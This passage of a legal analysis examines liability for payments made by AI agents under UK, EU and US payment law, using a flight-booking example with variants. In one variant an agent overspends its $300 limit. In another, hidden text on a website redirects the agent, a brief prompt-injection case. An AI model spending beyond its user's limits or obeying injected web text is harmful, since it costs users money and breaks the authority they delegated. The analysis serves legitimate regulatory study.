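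Mills writes that the EU is addressing agents' authorisation through its AI Act and the new payments directive. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop and use AI, but it does not determine whether a customer consented to a particular payment. A user in Paris whose agent misread the price limit would therefore face much the same argument over consent as a user in London.

### Does an agent's provider need a licence?

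In both the UK and the EU, a company needs a licence to offer payment initiation, the service of starting payments from other people's bank accounts. Whether an AI agent's provider needs one depends on what the agent does.

If an agent finds a flight and the user presses the button to pay, the agent's provider probably does not need a licence, because it has only helped with the shopping. If the agent connects to the user's bank and orders a transfer, the provider is probably initiating payments, so it would need a licence or have to work through a licensed company. Card payments are less clear. An agent that enters a saved card number at a checkout does not contact the user's bank; the shop's payment firm sends the request. The provider may therefore not need a licence, even though the agent chose the seller, the price and when to pay.

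The payment method is a poor basis for deciding which companies need a licence. An agent that misreads a limit does the same harm whether it pays by card or by transfer, but the user might be dealing with a licensed company in one case and an unregulated one in the other. In its consultation, the Treasury asks whether the definition of payment initiation is still suitable. Participants at a June discussion reported by Clifford Chance said regulators could adapt the existing licence to agents.

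The rules for payment initiators would need some adapting for AI agents. Under regulation 69 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment initiator must not change "the amount, the payee or any other feature" of the transaction the payer has specified. This suits a service that passes on a completed order. But a user who asks for any cheap flight has not specified a payee, so it is unclear whether an agent that chooses one complies. The initiator also must not ask for information it does not need for the payment, or use the information it has for any other purpose. An agent that checks its user's diary before booking may struggle to comply with this.

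A licence would make it easier for users and banks to hold the provider responsible. A licensed firm that initiates a payment must prove that its part of the process worked properly. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and if the initiator was at fault, it must immediately compensate the bank. A bank has no such statutory claim against an unlicensed provider. Licensed payment initiators must also carry insurance or a similar guarantee, which makes it more likely that they can pay what they owe.

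The provider would also benefit, because a bank cannot insist on a contract before accepting a licensed initiator's orders. The bank must treat those orders like orders from the customer unless it has objective reasons not to, and can refuse access only on evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use. A British bank would therefore find it harder to block all licensed agents the way Royal Bank of Canada blocked outside agents in October.

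The Treasury has also proposed giving licensed initiators the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments that vary in size and timing. This is meant to make bank transfers a better alternative to cards. An AI agent's provider could use such a mandate to pay a user's bills, and the bank could enforce the mandate's limits itself.

The main argument against requiring a licence is the cost, which large technology companies can bear more easily than new ones. One participant in the June discussion wanted relief for early-stage companies that handle few payments. A licensing requirement also cannot cover someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because nobody is providing a service.

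### Who should bear the loss?

The best argument for leaving the loss with the payer is that the user chose the agent, set the task and benefits from the time it saves. A user who has to pay for mistakes will set tighter limits and hesitate to trust an untested agent. Making users liable also stops them from blaming the agent for purchases they regret. However, users cannot inspect a model or correct its errors. The participants in Clifford Chance's discussion largely rejected the idea that disclosures could protect consumers, because people do not read or understand them. Another disadvantage, according to Bailey, is that users who are always liable may restrict their agents so tightly that they lose much of the benefit.

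Making the bank pay is faster for the user, who knows whom to contact and does not have to prove which company made the mistake. The bank can spread losses over many customers and prevent some losses by enforcing spending limits. But the bank would pay for errors it often could not see, and the company that made them would have little reason to improve. Mills expects a firm that cannot allocate liability for another company's agent to ask the customer to confirm every step, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Participants in the June discussion also warned that if regulators can reach only financial firms, those firms will bear most of the burden.

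The agent's provider can best prevent mistakes like the one in variant A. If thousands of agents misread "at most £300" in the same way, the provider can correct them all with one update, whereas each user would have to notice the problem separately. The provider also holds most of the records. But a small provider could not afford to refund every affected user. Participants in the discussion suggested compulsory insurance for larger transactions, which would help if insurers can estimate the risk. It may also be hard to divide responsibility between the company that sells the agent and the one that developed the model inside it.

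A merchant should arguably pay when it could have prevented the loss. A travel site controls what appears on its pages, and an airline can sometimes cancel a ticket and sell the seat again. Regulation 77 already requires a merchant or its payment firm to compensate the customer's bank if it did not accept strong customer authentication when the law required it. Pinsent Masons expects that regulators may also require retailers to check an agent's authority before completing a sale.

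An honest merchant usually cannot know what the user wanted. Protocols such as AP2 are designed to keep the user's maximum price from the seller. Clifford Chance's discussion included the example of an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. Many users would happily pay the extra £2, but others would demand a refund. If merchants bore that risk, they might accept agents only from a few large companies, which would then have considerable power over where people could shop.

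Sharing the loss would give several companies a reason to prevent it. With a fixed split, as in push-payment fraud, nobody has to investigate each case, but companies that did nothing wrong still pay. Dividing the loss by fault is fairer but more expensive. If four companies each spend two hours on a dispute at £40 an hour, the investigation costs £320, more than the £180 the agent overspent.

The existing rule for payment initiators is probably the best starting point. The bank refunds the user quickly and then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. Companies could settle small claims in bulk under agreed formulas and investigate only the large ones. For this to work, the law would have to define when an agent has exceeded its authority, and providers would have to be licensed or at least insured. The bank would still bear the loss when a user runs an open-weight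 agent at home, unless the law held the user responsible for the software they chose to run.

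## United States payment law and payments by AI agents

In the United States, liability for an AI agent's overpayment depends first on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers consumers' debit card payments and electronic transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers business payment orders and wire transfers. Like UK and EU law, Regulations E and Z limit what a consumer can lose on an unauthorised payment. But they also have explicit rules for customers who give someone else access to their money and later regret it, and those customers usually bear the loss.

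### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*).

The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the consumer's loss. Consumers who tell the bank within two business days of learning that a card or password has been stolen lose at most $50. If they take longer, they can lose up to $500. Suppose a thief takes $200 on the day the consumer notices the theft and another $900 the following week. A consumer who reports the theft the next day loses $50, but one who waits until the end of the following week can lose $500 if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the later transfers.

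Consumers must also report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that lists them. After that, there is no cap on further losses that a report would have prevented. People who use agents to avoid following every payment could miss this deadline. If a thief used a hijacked agent to take $100 a week for 20 weeks after the deadline, the consumer could lose all $2,000.

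*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, points out that in a dispute the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

### Does an agent count as someone the user gave access to?

Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer. An access device is a card, code or other means of accessing an account. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* adds that if this person, "such as a family member or co-worker", exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable". Kelvin Chen, the Consumer Bankers Association's head of policy, gave the example of a man who hands a friend his card to buy a sandwich, in an interview reported in Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?*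 (2026). If the friend buys a Tesla instead, Chen said, the man cannot ask the bank for the money back.

If the law treats an AI agent like a friend who was lent a debit card, a user who gives the agent a card and a $300 spending limit is liable for the full amount when it spends $480. The $50 and $500 liability caps apply only to unauthorised transfers, so they would not reduce the user's loss.

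The user may not get a refund by arguing that software is not a person. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes an agent. But an unauthorised transfer must come from "a person other than the consumer". If no other person started the payment, the bank can say that the consumer did, using software. If the agent's provider started it, the provider is an organisation, but the user gave it the card, so the payment would still not count as unauthorised.

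The user has a better argument if the agent paid with a token that only it could use, for one purchase and up to a fixed amount. Under the regulation, an access device is something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers, and such a token arguably does not meet that definition. The user could then say that they never gave the provider an access device, and that the provider had no authority to go over the limit. The bank could reply that the token is just a substitute for the card behind it. A user who typed in a banking password cannot argue that they never handed over an access device. Two users whose agents made the same mistake could therefore get different results because their providers built the checkout differently.

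Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on disputes between users and banks over agents' payments. Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, written for the law firm Goodwin Procter, considers these disputes "largely settled". On this view, users who share a password or card details with an agent bear the loss, as they would with a human helper. The bank bears it if the user had already told it to stop accepting the agent's payments, or if it broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it unclear at best whether the rule on shared passwords and card details covers agents. Tang's view is convincing for passwords and card numbers, but less so for limited tokens.

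Even if a user wins the argument about tokens, they still have to show that they received no benefit. In variant A of the Lisbon example, the agent bought two legs at 240 each, so the user has a return flight they can take.

The agent's provider may have its own duties under Regulation E, which also applies to a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide transfers. According to OBA (2022), a bankers' association, the CFPB applies this to payment apps that issue their own login and have no agreement with the bank. An agent platform that works the same way might have to refund unauthorised transfers itself. This would help consumers most after a theft, because if the agent merely misread its instructions, the provider could rely on the same exception as a bank.

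Under the official comment, users who stop trusting an agent remain liable for its transfers until they notify their bank that the agent no longer has permission, so deleting the app does not by itself end their liability.

### Credit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable to believe that someone is allowed to act for them, so this test is less favourable to the user than Regulation E's test of actual authority. An official comment again makes cardholders liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority they were given. State law decides whether authority exists, so the answer for AI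 agents could vary from state to state.

Even a small benefit to the cardholder can defeat a claim of unauthorised use. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which the court rejected such a claim from a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account.

In other ways, credit cards protect users better than debit cards. If someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50. The card issuer must reasonably investigate a claim before charging the cardholder, and the Truth in Lending Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, puts the burden of proof on the issuer.

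The two regulations also treat fraud differently, which could matter in variant B, where hidden text on a website redirected the agent. Regulation E's comment covers a criminal who obtained the access device by fraud, but the person who wrote the hidden text never obtained it. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, and a court could accept that this includes deceiving an agent into buying a ticket.

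Cardholders can also dispute a purchase they authorised. They can report a billing error if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed, and the CFPB says they need not contact the seller first. Separately, they can withhold payment from the card issuer over most claims they have against the seller, but they must first try to settle with the seller. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase took place depends on state law.

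These rights are designed to protect buyers from bad sellers. In variant A the airline supplied exactly the tickets the agent ordered, so the user probably has no claim against it to raise with the bank. The user probably has no claim over the cheap ticket for the wrong weekend either, for the same reason.

In a harder example from Tang, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. Tang expects some users to present ordinary disappointment as a failure of delivery. When they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss, so a small shop could pay for the mistakes of an agent it doesn't know. A merchant with too many chargebacks can also lose its ability to take cards.

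### Business payments and wire transfers

Businesses have much less protection. Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders, such as a code and a phone call. New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), makes an order binding on the customer "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

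To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar customers use. A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure for a weaker one, and agrees on record to be bound by it, cannot later argue that it was too weak.

If a company's AI agent uses the right credentials to wire $48,000 instead of $30,000, the company normally has to pay as long as the bank followed the security procedure. The New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* lets the company avoid paying for an unauthorised order if it proves that the order did not come, even indirectly, from a person it entrusted with payments, or from someone who got into its payment systems or got the information needed to defeat the security procedure from a source the company controlled. It makes no difference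 whether the company was at fault.

An attacker who hijacks the company's own agent has probably used a source the company controlled, so the company would pay. If the agent misread its instructions, the company could argue that no person caused the order. The bank could answer that the employee who set up the agent caused it indirectly.

A company can protect itself better by giving the bank a limit in advance. The bank must follow a customer's instruction restricting which orders it accepts if there is a record of the instruction, the instruction is consistent with their agreement and the bank has had time to act on it. If the company had told the bank to reject any order from the agent above $30,000, the $48,000 transfer would not bind the company under this rule. A signed mandate might serve as the record if the bank received it.

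Banks also have a reason to update their procedures, because the size and frequency of a customer's payments help determine whether a procedure is reasonable. A procedure designed for an employee who sends 20 transfers a month may not be reasonable for an agent that sends 2,000.

### The Lisbon flight under the three regimes

Suppose the amounts in the flight example are in dollars, so the limit was $300 and the agent paid $480. For Article 4A, suppose also that the user is a company that paid for the ticket by wire. Each cell gives the party likely to bear the loss and how certain that is. The ratings are judgements based on the wording of the rules, not on court decisions about agents.

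| Variant | Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Business wire (Article 4A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent misread the limit | User; moderate certainty | User; moderate certainty | Company; high certainty |
| B: hidden text redirected the agent | User; low certainty | User, bank or seller; low certainty | Company; moderate certainty |
| C: a thief took over the user's account | Bank, except for up to $50 if the user reports promptly; high certainty | Bank or seller; high certainty | Company, if the thief got in through its systems; moderate certainty |

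The payment method makes the biggest difference in variant C. A consumer loses little or nothing because the thief had no authority and the consumer gave the thief no access, but a company could lose the full amount in the same theft.

Users who cannot recover the money from a bank can try to recover it from the agent's provider. Tang considers this the most uncertain part of the law, because the payment statutes do not cover it and a court would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Few users would find going to court worthwhile for a loss of $180. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's discussions doubted that many people would bring such small claims, partly because providers' terms often require private arbitration and rule out class actions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* nevertheless reports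 that financial lawyers expect disputes over agents to test consumer protection law in court.

### The card networks' own rules

Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover promise cardholders that they will lose nothing on unauthorised payments. This removes the $50 charge that federal law allows, but does not settle whether a payment an agent makes by mistake is unauthorised.

According to Tang, Visa and Mastercard issued new rules or guidance on agents in 2026. Visa requires companies that provide agentic payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep detailed records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. The rules should therefore produce better evidence for disputes like variant A without determining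 who wins.

Users have these protections only when their agents pay by card. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose newer payment methods, such as stablecoins, that offer no chargebacks. How far Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency is also uncertain.

### What banks and consumer groups want

The Consumer Bankers Association based its January white paper on a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups. The association concluded that immediate changes to the law were unlikely and might be unnecessary. A small minority at the meeting wanted legislation. The association suggested that the industry consider private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks.

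Participants also discussed requiring AI providers to hold state licences, banning payments from merchants to providers for steering agents towards their products, and certifying agents that meet an industry standard. Licensing would let regulators demand financial guarantees, but existing state money transfer licences can cost $1 million and take two years to get.

Leaving the law unchanged benefits banks in one respect, because the exception for customers who share access, which the white paper calls a "trap", puts losses on the customer. But banks expect customers to ask them for help whatever the law says, and fear losing goodwill if they refuse. In a later article, *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the association put more weight on legal clarity and argued that the 1978 act had helped electronic payments grow by settling who was liable. Private rules can give only some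 of that clarity, because they can provide for refunds but cannot change which payments are unauthorised under Regulation E.

Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, attended the meeting. The white paper reports that consumer advocates supported rules based on principles rather than on a particular technology. But the paper is weak evidence of these two groups' views on liability, because speakers at the meeting remained anonymous and attending did not mean endorsing the paper.

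### Regulators, Congress and the states

When the white paper came out, federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agentic payments. In April the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators revised their guidance on how banks manage model risk, but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Backbase, a banking software company. Even if it had covered agentic AI, that guidance would not have settled who bears the losses from payments made by a customer's agent. In August Backbase wrote that regulators had still not updated Regulation E for agents. The CFPB could resolve much of the uncertainty with an official comment on whether giving a token to an agent counts as handing over an access device.

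Members of Congress discussed AI agents alongside stablecoins and digital securities on 2 September, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

Meanwhile, banks made their own rules. In October, major American banks were detecting and removing outside agents operating in customers' accounts without the bank's permission (PYMNTS, *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts*, 2026). A month later, Wells Fargo updated its online terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

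Such terms can do less than they may appear to. Under Regulation E, a bank's agreement with a consumer can reduce the consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers but cannot raise it above the federal limits. A bank therefore cannot use its terms to make a customer pay for the thief's transfers in variant C. In variant A, the terms mostly repeat what the official comment says about people who exceed their authority. The terms could still discourage customers from claiming refunds they are owed.

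By 8 December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Patchwork of AI Rules as Washington Pushes Adoption* (2026) reported that federal regulators had given banks more discretion over AI during the year, while states had added requirements.

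States can protect consumers further, because a state law that sets a lower limit on the consumer's liability takes precedence over both regulations. To help consumers in variant A, a state law would also have to cover payments that federal law treats as authorised. If only some states did this, a user's chance of a refund for the same mistake would depend on where they lived.
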